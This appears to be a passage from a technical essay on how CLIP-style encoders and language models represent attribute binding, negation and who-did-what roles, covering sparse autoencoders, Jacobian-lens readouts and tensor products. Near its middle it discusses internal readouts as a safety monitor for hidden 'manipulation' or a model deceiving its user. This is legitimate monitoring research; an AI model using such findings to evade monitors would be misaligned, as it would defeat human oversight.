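Kang and colleagues argue that more data won't solve the problem, because the geometry of the space causes it. According to their abstract, no CLIP-like space can correctly do any two of these at once: represent basic descriptions, bind attributes to objects, represent spatial relations and represent negation. Their proofs cover only the pairs that include basic descriptions. That would be enough to rule out a space that does all four, but it leaves open whether a space could, for example, represent both negation and spatial relations.

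They define a CLIP-like space as a pair of functions that give every picture and every text its own vector of length 1 in N dimensions, with cosine as the only measure of similarity. They consider a simplified world with at most N object concepts, none of which overlaps with another, and one representative picture and text for each. They also assume perfect encoders, which put every vector in its ideal place if there is one. The main requirements are these:

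| Ability | What the space must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Basic description | A picture of x scores higher with "x" than with "y", and a picture of x and y scores higher with "x" than with "z". Pictures of the same object with different attributes are closer than pictures of different objects. |
| Attribute binding | A picture of an object with attribute a scores higher with "a" than one of the same object with attribute b. Pictures with the same objects and attributes in different pairings have different vectors. |
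| Spatial relations | Pictures of the same objects in different positions have different vectors, and pictures that share a relation are closer than pictures that do not. |
| Negation | "Not x" is less similar to "x" than to any other text, and a picture of x scores lower with "not x" than with other texts. "Not x" and "not y" are more similar than "x" and "y", since most things are neither. |

The proof for basic description and attribute binding starts with a picture of two objects. Kang and colleagues look for the vector that is as close as possible to both objects and as far as possible from all the others, and find that it is the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled to length 1:

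i(car, ball) = (i(car) + i(ball)) / ‖i(car) + i(ball)‖

They then write the vector for a red car as the vector for a car, slightly shrunk, plus some amount of "red":

i(red car) = (1 − δ) i(car) + p t(red)

The amount p depends only on δ and on the angle between "red" and the object. If red suits cars and balls equally well, p is the same for both, and likewise for black with an amount q. Adding the objects gives a vector in the direction of

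(1 − δ)(i(car) + i(ball)) + p t(red) + q t(black)

whether the car is red and the ball black or the other way round. The two pictures therefore have the same vector, which contradicts the second requirement for attribute binding.

The proof depends on combining things by addition, first objects with attributes and then objects with each other. But the requirements in the table are inequalities, and these don't force anyone to add. Let u be the vector that the two pictures share, and let b be a direction at right angles to u and to the captions "car", "ball", "penguin", "red" and "black". We can move the pictures apart along b:

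red car, black ball: (u + ½b) / √1.25
black car, red ball: (u − ½b) / √1.25

Each of those five captions still scores the same with both pictures, at about 0.89 times its earlier score, so "car" still scores higher than "penguin". But the cosine between the two pictures is now (1 − ¼)/(1 + ¼) = 0.6. If each full caption has the same vector as its picture, it scores 1 with the right picture and 0.6 with the wrong one. When Kang and colleagues simulated adding random noise to their sums, the cosine between the pictures stayed close to 1. However, random noise does not systematically encode pairings, and they require only that the cosine be below 1.

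Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, generalizes this reply. He restates the requirements as two conditions. Each picture must score higher by a fixed margin with its own caption than with any other scene's caption, and objects in the picture must rank above absent ones. He proves that some arrangement of unit vectors satisfies both, so any proof that CLIP-like models cannot bind attributes needs a further assumption. His version does not cover negation.

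Kang and colleagues use a similar optimisation for negation and conclude that the ideal vector for "not chair" points in exactly the opposite direction to the vector for a chair. "Not chair" and "not penguin" are then no more similar than "chair" and "penguin", which violates the last requirement. The inequalities again allow an alternative. Suppose a picture of a chair has the vector (0.96, 0, 0.28), and the captions have the following vectors.

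| Caption | Vector | Score with the picture of a chair |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | (1, 0, 0) | 0.96 |
| Not penguin | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 0.22 |
| Penguin | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Not chair | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.35 |

The third coordinate marks polarity. "Not chair" and "not penguin" have a cosine of 0.64, compared with 0 for "chair" and "penguin", and "not chair" is further from "chair" than from either of the other two captions. The four captions meet all the negation requirements and still describe the chair correctly, so the stated conditions don't contradict each other. The impossibility comes from the additional requirement that each vector be at the optimum of a particular formula.

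### Keeping the patches and words apart

Kang and colleagues' repair is useful even if the theorem is weaker than they claim. Before CLIP produces its single vector for a picture, it has a vector for each small patch, as well as one for each token of the caption. Kang and colleagues compute the cosine between every token vector and every patch vector, which gives a grid of 30 by 197 numbers, and train a small network with two convolutional layers to turn the grid into a score. The grid's rows preserve word order and its columns preserve the positions of the patches. For words such as "above" and "not", whose CLIP vectors matched nothing useful in the pictures, they replace the row with a fixed random pattern that the network can learn to recognise.

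After training on about 20,000 examples, the version trained on ordinary photographs scored 39.9 per cent on CLEVR-bind and 63.7 on WhatsUp, roughly double the scores of the underlying CLIP model. On NegBench it improved less, from 41.5 to 48.6, and a version trained on synthetic pictures fell to 38.8. Accuracy on an ordinary recognition task, naming flowers, also dropped from 67.7 to 43.7 per cent.

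The extra training data alone doesn't explain the gain on WhatsUp. When Kang and colleagues used the same synthetic data to fine-tune CLIP, or to train a small network on its two final vectors, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 25 per cent. With the grid, accuracy was 62.6 per cent, or 48.6 per cent without the special rows.

Other papers have tried to fix negation while keeping one vector per picture. *SpaceVLM* (2025) models negation using regions of CLIP's space. The vectors for "dog" form a compact cluster, so one can check whether a picture's vector lies inside or outside it. *HANCLIP* (2026) uses hyperbolic geometry and trains the model to place affirmed and negated descriptions in separate regions. It reports better sensitivity to negation in all four models tested.

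### What the single vectors contain

CLIP can score low even when its final vectors contain the needed information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that CLIP treats a caption as a bag of words when it compares text with pictures, but that the vectors from either encoder alone reveal which attribute goes with which object. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh investigated how both findings could be true in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026).

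They first estimated a vector for each object, such as a red cube, by averaging CLIP's vectors for all scenes that contained it. Sums of two object vectors accounted for up to 92 per cent of the variance in CLIP's vectors for captions and 84 per cent for pictures. Subtracting one object's vector from a scene's vector and adding another's gave a vector very close to that of the edited scene. In one set of rendered pictures, the edited vector retrieved the right scene every time.

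This supports the first equation in Kang and colleagues' proof, at least approximately, but not the second. If the vector for a red cube were only "red" plus "cube", removing the separate concepts' contributions would leave nothing to identify the objects. When Uselis and colleagues removed these contributions, a probe's accuracy on pictures fell from 94 to 5 per cent for concepts, but only from 96 to 85 per cent for whole objects. On captions, its accuracy for objects was still 99 per cent. CLIP's vectors therefore contain information specific to the combination of concepts.

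CLIP seems to lack a general rule for combining concepts. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from lists of colours and shapes, then tested them on combinations they had not seen. The predicted vectors usually revealed the right concepts, with over 80 per cent accuracy once training covered more than 30 per cent of the objects. But accuracy for whole objects in pictures never exceeded 20 per cent, even with the largest networks. Uselis and colleagues infer that each encoder has learned its combinations more or less one by one, so nothing ensures that the image and text encoders will match on a new one. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, because the tests show only that the combinations are hard to predict for the kinds of network they tried.

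They also trained pairs of small transformers from scratch, using one vector of 512 numbers per scene and the standard cosine score. The scenes were lists of symbols for up to two objects, and every object in the test scenes was new to the model. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy at telling correct objects from swapped ones rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects seen in training increased from 30 to 40 per cent. With only 400 objects, the models needed to see about half of them in training. This is a counterexample to the idea that a single vector and a cosine cannot support binding, although the data were synthetic and the test did not include negation.

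The successful models appeared to combine concepts by multiplication as well as addition. Multiplication helps because the result can depend on which colour goes with which object. For example, let red be 2, black 1, car 3 and ball 1. Adding all four numbers gives 7 however we pair them, but multiplying within each object and then adding gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 for a red car and black ball, and 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 for a black car and red ball. Tensor products, an older method of binding, use the same idea.

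*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could separate negated captions from the originals with at least 99 per cent accuracy at the fourth layer of three CLIP text encoders. A classifier can do this by detecting the word "not", so the result is evidence that CLIP represents polarity, but it does not show that CLIP represents what the "not" applies to.

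### Why ordinary training doesn't teach it

If binding is possible, we need another explanation for why CLIP is so bad at it. Lo's answer is that the contrastive objective hardly rewards it. He compares a model that binds correctly with one that gives every rearrangement of a caption the same score. Apart from a small extra term, the difference in loss is at most

(π + π′) log 2

where π is how often training presents a caption's own swapped version as the wrong answer, and π′ is how often a randomly chosen wrong caption happens to contain the same words. If the two rates add up to one in a million, learning to bind reduces the loss by less than 0.000001. NegCLIP's gain on swapped attributes fits this account, since its training deliberately raised π.

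The text encoder also limits what any image encoder can do. For a given picture, the difference between two captions' scores cannot exceed the distance between the captions' vectors. If the text encoder gives "a red car and a black ball" and its swapped version nearly the same vector, their scores will be close for every picture. Lo measured these distances in 18 models and found that all of them separated swapped captions by only about 25 to 35 per cent of what their treatment of similar captions would allow.

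He does find a more lasting limit for one family of codes. These codes build a vector for a nested structure by repeatedly multiplying parts by markers for their roles and adding the results. With b parts at each level and D levels of nesting, swapping two parts at the bottom changes the cosine by only 2/b^D in the ideal case. With two parts per level, the change falls from 1 at the first level to 0.25 at the third. At 512 dimensions, the length of CLIP's vectors, his simulations could reliably detect such swaps only down to the second level. The limit may not apply to an encoder that builds its vectors differently.

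### How far the result reaches

Kang and colleagues' result concerns a system that encodes a whole caption as one vector and uses that vector only by computing its cosine with another. The later layers of a language model can combine the vectors of different tokens in ways that a cosine cannot. So even if the theorem held without extra assumptions, it would not show that vectors in general cannot represent propositions.

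Removing the single cosine score would not be enough to solve negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models that answer questions instead of ranking captions by cosine, using 7,379 two-choice questions about pictures. The models did much worse when the question contained a negation. As the models grew larger, performance first fell and then rose.

A CLIP score also differs from a judgement that a caption is true or false. For a picture of a red car, "The car is black" is false, but "The driver is French" could be true or false. Contrastive training treats both as captions of other pictures and lowers both scores.

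## Why a list of active features does not say who did what

A language model is not limited to one vector and a cosine, so its activations may contain a usable record of who did what. The usual tools for reading activations can miss it. If each active feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) stands for a single concept, "Paris is north of Rome" and "Rome is north of Paris" may produce the same list of active features.

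### Adding vectors loses the order

Suppose a model gives each concept a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else:

Paris = (1, 0, 0)
Rome = (0, 1, 0)
north of = (0, 0, 1)

If the model represents a sentence by adding up the vectors of its concepts, both sentences come out the same:

Paris + north of + Rome = (1, 1, 1)
Rome + north of + Paris = (1, 1, 1)

A sum is the same in any order, so longer or more complicated vectors would not help. Giving some concepts more weight than others would not help either, as long as Paris has the same weight in both sentences. No probe, however powerful, can recover the order from the sum, because both sentences produce the same vector.

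Language models can usually answer questions about which city a sentence places further north, so their activations must differ somewhere between the two sentences. The difference could lie in the weights, in extra features that depend on a concept's role, or in how the information is spread across several tokens' vectors. Researchers usually apply an SAE to one token's vector at a time.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways in which a network could record such differences. They illustrate the problem with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck, which have the same sum. One remedy is to multiply the two vectors by different matrices before adding them:

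r = Ax + By

For example, A could put the subject in the first two places of a longer vector and B could put the object in the next two, leaving the fifth place for *north of*:

| Statement | Paris as subject | Rome as subject | Paris as object | Rome as object | North of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is north of Rome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rome is north of Paris | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a real network, the two roles would probably share the same dimensions and differ only in direction. Transformers could plausibly do something like this, since each attention head applies its own matrix to the information it moves. Wattenberg and Viégas caution, however, that the parallel is not exact.

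A list of these role-specific features shows which city is north of which when the vector holds one statement, but not when it holds two. In both "Paris is north of Rome and Oslo is north of Berlin" and "Paris is north of Berlin and Oslo is north of Rome", Paris and Oslo are subjects and Rome and Berlin are objects. The list gives every city the right role but does not show which subject goes with which object.

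### Several features for one concept, and none for some combinations

If a network uses a code like Ax + By, an SAE will tend to find two features for Paris, one for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. With two roles, m concepts would produce 2m features, and longer lists or nested structures would multiply them further. A researcher who found only the subject feature and labelled it "Paris" would wrongly conclude that the concept was absent whenever Paris was the object.

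Echo features could also make interventions fail. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word to each word's vector, so that t(i) becomes t(i) + A t(i−1), and suppose v is the direction for toxic language. After this layer, v marks a toxic current word and Av marks a toxic previous word. A probe trained on the last word of each prompt, which might be a harmless "the", could learn to rely on Av and predict toxicity well. But subtracting Av from the activations might do little to reduce the output's toxicity, because the toxicity of the current word would remain. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest this may be one reason other researchers have found that the best direction for predicting a behaviour is often not the best one for changing it.

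They also warn that a search for features may miss relational information altogether. Codes that multiply concepts together, such as tensor products, can produce a different direction for every pair. A network with 10,000 concepts would then have up to 100 million directions for pairs, most of them very rare. An SAE might find "inspiring" and "architecture" because each is common in the training data, but miss "inspiring architecture" because the pair is rare. A network might also link two tokens by giving them matching identifiers that are effectively random from one text to the next, which would leave no stable direction to find.

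Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge that these arguments are conjectural, but they point to a suggestive example in an earlier dictionary from a small language model. That dictionary had one feature for prepositions in scientific and statistical writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single feature for English prepositions in general.

### A feature for every proposition

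One could reply that features can stand for whole propositions, and Chalmers allows that a few may. If one feature meant that Paris is north of Rome and another meant that Rome is north of Paris, a list of active features would distinguish the two propositions without further structure.

Giving each proposition its own feature would take a very large number of features. A thousand place names yield 999,000 statements of the form "X is north of Y", so 1,000 entities and 100 such relations yield 99.9 million propositions. Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet could cover about a third of them, even if it contained nothing else. Including the negation of each proposition doubles the total, and real models have information about far more than 1,000 entities.

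This count rules out a complete catalogue, but a model could still have a distinct vector for each proposition. A code with 1,000 subject features, 1,000 object features and 100 relation features could generate all 99.9 million vectors from 2,100 components. The model could also have dedicated features for a few very common propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A catalogue is likely to leave out the uncommon ones, such as a claim about a particular user in a particular conversation.

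Lewis Smith, a Google DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, gives a more general reason for doubt in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He accepts that networks represent many features as directions, but doubts the stronger claim that they represent all or nearly all features this way and that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. If both assumptions held, a long enough list of features would describe a model completely.

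Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with too many entries could instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as *red circle*. The standard training objective for SAEs can favour this. If *red* and *circle* are directions of length 1 at right angles, representing both separately takes a total weight of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them takes a weight of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty on weights is smaller.

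The nine features would reconstruct the activations well but would not show what a red circle and a red square have in common. Likewise, a dictionary with separate features for "Paris is north of Rome" and "Rome is north of Paris" would distinguish the propositions without showing that both are about Paris. Smith compares this to the practice of a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who gives every number its own name and cannot see why that defeats the purpose of a number system.

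Smith also argues that a system can act on information that no single internal state represents. His example is AlphaZero, a chess program that chooses its moves partly by searching through possible continuations. It may choose one move over another because of the whole search, with no internal state that represents the reasons. If language models sometimes work like this, a proposition could shape a model's behaviour without appearing as a feature in any dictionary. Smith sees this mainly as a problem for plans to prove a model safe by checking all of its features. Researchers can find particular worrying features even if some of what shapes the model's behaviour does not appear as a feature.

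### Curves and surfaces instead of directions

Some researchers want to replace single directions with larger geometric units. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, arranges days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours along smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds. Moving an activation gradually from the Wednesday position to the Thursday position changed the model's output just as gradually. SAEs tended to break the manifolds into overlapping fragments, which may explain why individual SAE features are sometimes hard to interpret and why amplifying one can have erratic effects.

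A manifold can show where Paris and Rome lie relative to each other, but not which of them a sentence places in the north. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation vector as

h = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + f₃(m₃) + …

where m₁ is a point on the first manifold, f₁ places that point in activation space, and so on. This is still a sum. A sentence about two cities would need two points from the manifold of cities, and f(Paris) + f(Rome) is the same in either order. We could give subjects and objects separate copies of the manifold, but then the separate copies would mark the roles, and the manifold's shape would contribute nothing to the distinction.

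Bhalla and colleagues also suggest finding manifolds by grouping SAE features according to how often they are active together. This can reunite the fragments of one curve, but it would not distinguish our two sentences, because the features for *Paris*, *Rome* and *north of* are active together in both.

### Small transformers that researchers can take apart

It is easier to test whether SAEs miss relational information in practice on a network whose workings are already known. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies a two-layer transformer trained to retrieve facts. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a team member's account of what appears to be the same experiment, gives more detail. Each prompt lists five to eight comma-separated facts of the form "Alice lives in Paris" and ends with a query about one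 of them. After training on 16 million examples, the network answered every test query correctly.

The researchers found that at the comma after each fact, one attention head in the first layer writes an "address" made up of the first entity and the relation, here *Alice* and *lives in*. Another head writes the content to be retrieved, *Paris*. When the query arrives, the second layer compares it with the address at each comma and copies the content from the comma whose address matches.

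There were 1,000 possible addresses, and a probe identified the right one with 100 per cent accuracy. The network could have learned a separate vector for each, but it had learned something close to a sum:

address(entity, relation) ≈ μ + u(entity) + v(relation)

Here μ is the average address. This formula accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variance among the 1,000 address vectors. Addition causes no confusion because an entity can't be mistaken for a relation and each fact has its own comma. An intervention confirmed that the network used the addresses. When the researchers copied the address of the correct fact onto another fact, the network's output was split between the two answers. When they also corrupted the original address, the output switched clearly to the wrong answer.

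They then trained SAEs with 1,024 features on the same activations. One SAE reconstructed more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the network still performed perfectly when it ran on reconstructed activations. The individual features were less informative. For each entity, relation or address, the researchers found the feature that best identified it and calculated an F1 score. This score combines the share of the feature's activations that are correct with the share of relevant cases in which the feature is active, and its maximum is 1.

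| What the feature should pick out | Where the SAE was trained | Average best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Output of the address head | 0.778 |
| First entity | Output of the address head | 0.585 |
| Content to be retrieved | After the first layer | 0.958 |
| Entity and relation together | After the first layer | 0.195 |

The score of 0.195 is low partly because the researchers looked for a separate feature for each full address. If the network builds addresses by adding an entity to a relation, an SAE could correctly find those components without having a feature for each combination. The SAE also had only 1,024 features, too few to have one for each of the 1,000 addresses and each of the 100 possible contents. The scores for separate entities and relations are therefore more informative. They are well below 1 even at the head where the address appears alone, although a probe could read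 both without error.

The problem may come partly from SAEs rather than from the idea of sparse features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* argues that SAEs lose accuracy because they use a fixed encoder to find the active features in one step, whereas older methods solve a new optimisation problem for each activation vector. Similar addresses may exist in larger models. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B Instruct uses separate directions to encode which entity and which relation an attribute belongs to.

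Another small transformer kept track of order in a way that the one-hot example did not allow for. *Order by Scale* reports that it represented an ordered pair as a weighted sum in which the relative size of the weights carried the order. To adapt our example, the larger weight could mark the subject:

0.7 Paris + 0.3 Rome + north of = (0.7, 0.3, 1)
0.3 Paris + 0.7 Rome + north of = (0.3, 0.7, 1)

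A list of active features is the same for both sentences unless it also includes the weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on this kind of network, whose task was to copy two items in order. In one SAE, the activation of one feature had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more attention the network gave to the first item than to the second. For 98 per cent of the features, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Scaling the strongly correlated feature made the network swap the two items in 49.8 per cent of all its outputs, and in 77.8 per cent of those where the feature was active.

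Reducing SAE features to "on" or "off" could therefore discard the order. But the weights can also be hard to interpret. In a language model, a higher weight for Paris might mean that Paris is the subject, or that the passage is mostly about Paris. Weights also don't show which cities belong together when a passage contains two statements, since Paris and Oslo would both have high weights and Rome and Berlin would both have low ones. So far the evidence for this code comes from a toy network, and the researchers have not yet looked for it in a full language model.

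### Words a model is ready to say

A different method uses the model's own vocabulary as the dictionary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) assigns a direction in activation space to every token in the vocabulary. Adding the "spider" direction to an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at that point or later.

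To find these directions, they measure how a small change in the activation vector at layer ℓ and token t would change the final layer's vectors at that token and the ones after it. A matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, records these effects. It is different for every text, so they average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, token t), for t′ ≥ t

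The average matters because the Jacobian for a single text would mix the model's general readiness to say a word with whatever that text happened to require. Next, they multiply an activation vector h by J and apply the model's usual last step, which turns a final vector into a score for every token:

scores = W · norm(J h)

Here W is the model's output matrix and norm rescales the vector. The readout is the highest-scoring tokens. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the readout included "nine" at one layer and "seven" at later ones, although the model wrote neither word.

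Usually no more than about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the vectors that are sums of a few J-lens directions with positive weights. They argue that it works somewhat like the "global workspace", which some neuroscientists believe makes selected information available throughout the brain.

The J-space part of an activation has a large effect on what the model reports, though for typical concepts it accounts for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the concept's vector. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then swapped the chosen item's representation for another's. Swapping J-lens directions put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. Swapping only the J-space part of the concept vectors did so in 59 per cent, and swapping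 the much larger remainder, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5 per cent.

This makes the workspace attractive for safety monitoring. In some safety evaluations, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the readout when the model's output contained no sign of them. But Gurnee and colleagues note that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three concepts fit together, and they leave open whether the workspace has further structure. The method provides only one direction per token at each layer, so it has no separate entries for the user as deceiver and the user as deceived. Any information about roles would have to be in the weights, in additional words such as "victim", or outside the workspace.

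### Testing the workspace for roles

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this on the open models Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last had been trained to follow instructions. Their motivating example is the difference between a model that plans to deceive the user and a user who plans to deceive the model.

The sentences were simpler, with three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and four grammatical constructions, including active and passive. Within each set of four sentences, whether a person was the agent, who does something, or the patient, who has it done to them, varied independently of whether that person came first or second. This gave 600 sets, or 2,400 sentences, for each model. A model that always treated the first person as the agent would get half of them wrong.

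In the paper's example, the model reads a sentence about a doctor and a lawyer, then a question about who treated someone. The measure log(P(doctor) / P(lawyer)) compares the probabilities of the two answers, and is positive if the model gives "doctor" the higher probability.

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds for "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | 8.37 |
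| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | −2.38 |

The model favours the right answer every time, so it must have some internal record of the roles.

#### Decoding

Dawlah and colleagues looked for that record about three-quarters of the way through each network. They divided the activation vector into its J-space part, built from the 16 most active J-lens directions, and the remainder. For comparison, they projected the vector onto a random 16-dimensional subspace. They trained linear probes to tell agents from patients at the last token of the sentence. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

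| What the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Everything outside J-space | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

Removing the J-space part barely hurt the probes' performance, and probes given only that part did no better than probes given a random subspace of the same size. The probes could use the weights of the J-lens directions as well as their presence, so they should have detected a simple code like the one in *Order by Scale* if J-space contained one. Dawlah and colleagues also tried probes that multiply pairs of numbers, which can detect products of roles and fillers, but these did worse on J-space than on the random subspace.

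The high scores for the whole residual stream do not show that the probes learned to recognise agents in general, because the probes were tested on the same pairs of people they were trained on. A probe that had learned this from sentences about doctors, nurses, teachers and students should also identify the agent in a sentence about a driver and a passenger. At the last token, accuracy on such new pairs was 0.283 for the whole residual stream and 0.320 for J-space, both well below chance. Reversing every answer would have given 0.717 and 0.680, so the probes had learned something systematic that usually gave the wrong answer for new pairs. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to how the probes were set up, but do not identify the cause.

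Reading the activation at the person's own token gave more sensible results. Accuracy on new pairs was 0.594 to 0.644 for the whole residual stream, compared with 0.510 to 0.524 for J-space. This is evidence of a general but weak code for roles outside the workspace. On Qwen, a random subspace reached 0.713, well above the 0.594 for the full vector that contains it.

Dawlah and colleagues asked their question after the sentence, which may also have put the workspace at a disadvantage. Gurnee and colleagues found that what enters J-space depends on the task. When they asked Claude in advance to name the tense of a passage, "past" appeared in the readout as Claude read. When they asked it only to predict the next word, "past" did not appear, although the prediction was in the right tense. A transformer's activations at one token can't depend on later tokens, so a question after the sentence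 could not have prompted the models to load the roles into the workspace while reading it. Asking the question first would be a fairer test. The readouts suggest that the order could matter, since the most active directions included grammatical terms such as "noun", "verb" and "Passive", mixed with noise.

#### Steering

Next, Dawlah and colleagues tried to change the roles by pushing the activation along a fitted direction. In Gemma-3-12B, a push towards "agent" raised the log-odds of naming the person as agent by 0.94, and a push the other way lowered them by 0.99. A random push of the same size had almost no effect. Gemma-3-27B-IT responded similarly, but Qwen did not.

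A push can change the answer without changing who the model represents as doing what. In the example above, the average log-odds for "doctor" are 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. A push that simply makes the model keener to answer "doctor" might add 1 to both, leaving the gap at 10.25. A push that turns the doctor into the agent should have most of its effect where the doctor was the patient, which would narrow the gap. Dawlah and colleagues therefore measured

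binding score = −½ (change in gap from pushing towards agent + change in gap from pushing towards patient)

A positive score would be evidence that the push had changed the roles. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the score was −0.181 with the strongest push. A control push along the direction for someone not in the sentence, such as a chef, gave −0.216. The other two models showed no effect on roles beyond that of the controls either.

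This is unsurprising given how they fitted the direction. They calculated which change to the activation would most increase the score of one person's name relative to the other's, then averaged the result over sentences where that person was the agent and sentences where that person was the patient. The resulting direction should raise the name's relative score whatever the person's role. A second method, which subtracted the average activation for patients from the average for agents, would have been more relevant, but the directions it found at the last token were too unstable to use.

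A more basic problem, which Dawlah and colleagues accept, is that their edits may have been too weak to affect the roles. To check that the edits worked, they swapped the J-lens components for two people, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should have made the model more likely to name the other person. The probability rose by at most 0.0048, short of their preset minimum of 0.05, and the check failed on all three models. One possible reason is that they edited a single token at a single layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues made their swaps at every token.

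#### Ablation

The last experiment tested whether the models could still identify who did what after the ten most active J-lens directions were deleted from the activation. The control question was which of the two people matched a professional description, which doesn't depend on roles. The measure was the proportional loss on the role question minus the proportional loss on the control question.

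Qwen was almost unaffected, with a difference of 0.014, even though the deletion changed its activations about five times as much as deleting random directions did. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, deletion at the person's token reduced accuracy on the role question from 0.990 to 0.740, while accuracy on the control question stayed at 0.920. The difference was 0.275, compared with 0.006 for random directions, and two other versions of the lens gave similar results. The same deletion had no effect at the sentence's last token.

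Gemma-3-12B is harder to classify. Ablation at the person's token lowered its accuracy on the role question from 0.883 to 0.736. The difference was 0.273, almost the same as in the larger model, compared with 0.101 when random directions were deleted. Dawlah and colleagues do not count this as role-specific damage, because the two questions were not equally difficult for the model and its accuracy on the control question also fell. Their conclusion that ablation harmed role assignment in one model out of three depends on that exclusion.

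The damage to Gemma-3-27B-IT suggests that the workspace plays some part, but it does not show that the workspace stores the roles. The deleted directions may instead contain something that later layers need to work out or report the roles. Gemma-3-27B-IT is both larger than Gemma-3-12B and trained to follow instructions, and either difference could matter. Testing the 27B model without instruction training would help separate them.

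A readout that contains "model", "user" and "deceive" could still give a safety monitor good reason to examine a conversation, which is how Gurnee and colleagues suggest using it. To find out who is deceiving whom, the monitor would probably also have to read the rest of the activation, where the probes decoded nearly all of the information about roles.

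## How language models tie entities to roles

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks face a dilemma. Either they fail to explain why a system that can represent Paris as north of Rome can also represent Rome as north of Paris, or they merely implement a set of symbols and rules, which provide the real explanation. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied with **tensor product representations**, a way to build structured representations out of vectors. He first presented them in 1987 and described them at length in 1990.

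### Tensor products

In Smolensky's scheme each filler has a vector, and so does each role. Binding multiplies a filler's vector f by its role's vector r, and the representation of the whole is the sum over all the roles:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table in which the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of f times the j-th number of r. Let the vectors be

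Paris = (1, 2)
Rome = (3, 1)
subject = (1, 1)
object = (1, −1)

We can leave out *north of*, which would need a third role and is the same in both sentences. With a semicolon between the rows of each table, the two sentences come out as

Paris is north of Rome: (1, 1; 2, 2) + (3, −3; 1, −1) = (4, −2; 3, 1)
Rome is north of Paris: (3, 3; 1, 1) + (1, −1; 2, −2) = (4, 2; 3, −1)

Adding the two city vectors without roles would have given (4, 3) both times. With roles, the tables differ, and we can recover the fillers from them. Multiplying the first table by half the subject vector, (½, ½), gives (1, 2), which is Paris, and multiplying the second gives (3, 1), which is Rome. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) note in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that this recovery is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of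 the others.

The two tables are √20, or about 4.47, apart, so the two propositions lie at different points in a space even though the vectors for Paris and Rome are the same in both. Propositional structure can therefore be geometric, provided that we look at composed representations. The distances among vectors for single concepts, such as city names presented one at a time, do not depend on which sentence the model reads next.

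Matching this richer geometry across models would still leave an ambiguity like the one in the reflection argument. Changing the sign of the second column swaps the two role vectors, which turns each table into the other. Doing this to every statement a model represents changes no distances. Two models could therefore match perfectly even though the vector that marks subjects in one marks objects in the other.

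Tensor products are large. Fillers with 1,000 numbers and roles with 100 would produce tables of 100,000. McCoy and colleagues use a version that a network could fit into an ordinary activation vector:

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here W is a matrix that compresses the table, and b is a constant vector. For a given role, multiplying the filler by the role vector and then by W is the same as multiplying the filler by a single matrix. The formula therefore covers the code Ax + By, which uses one matrix for subjects and another for objects.

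Smolensky proposed a way that a network could represent structure. Whether networks trained only to predict text do anything similar is an empirical question, and the first studies of it described something simpler.

### Binding IDs

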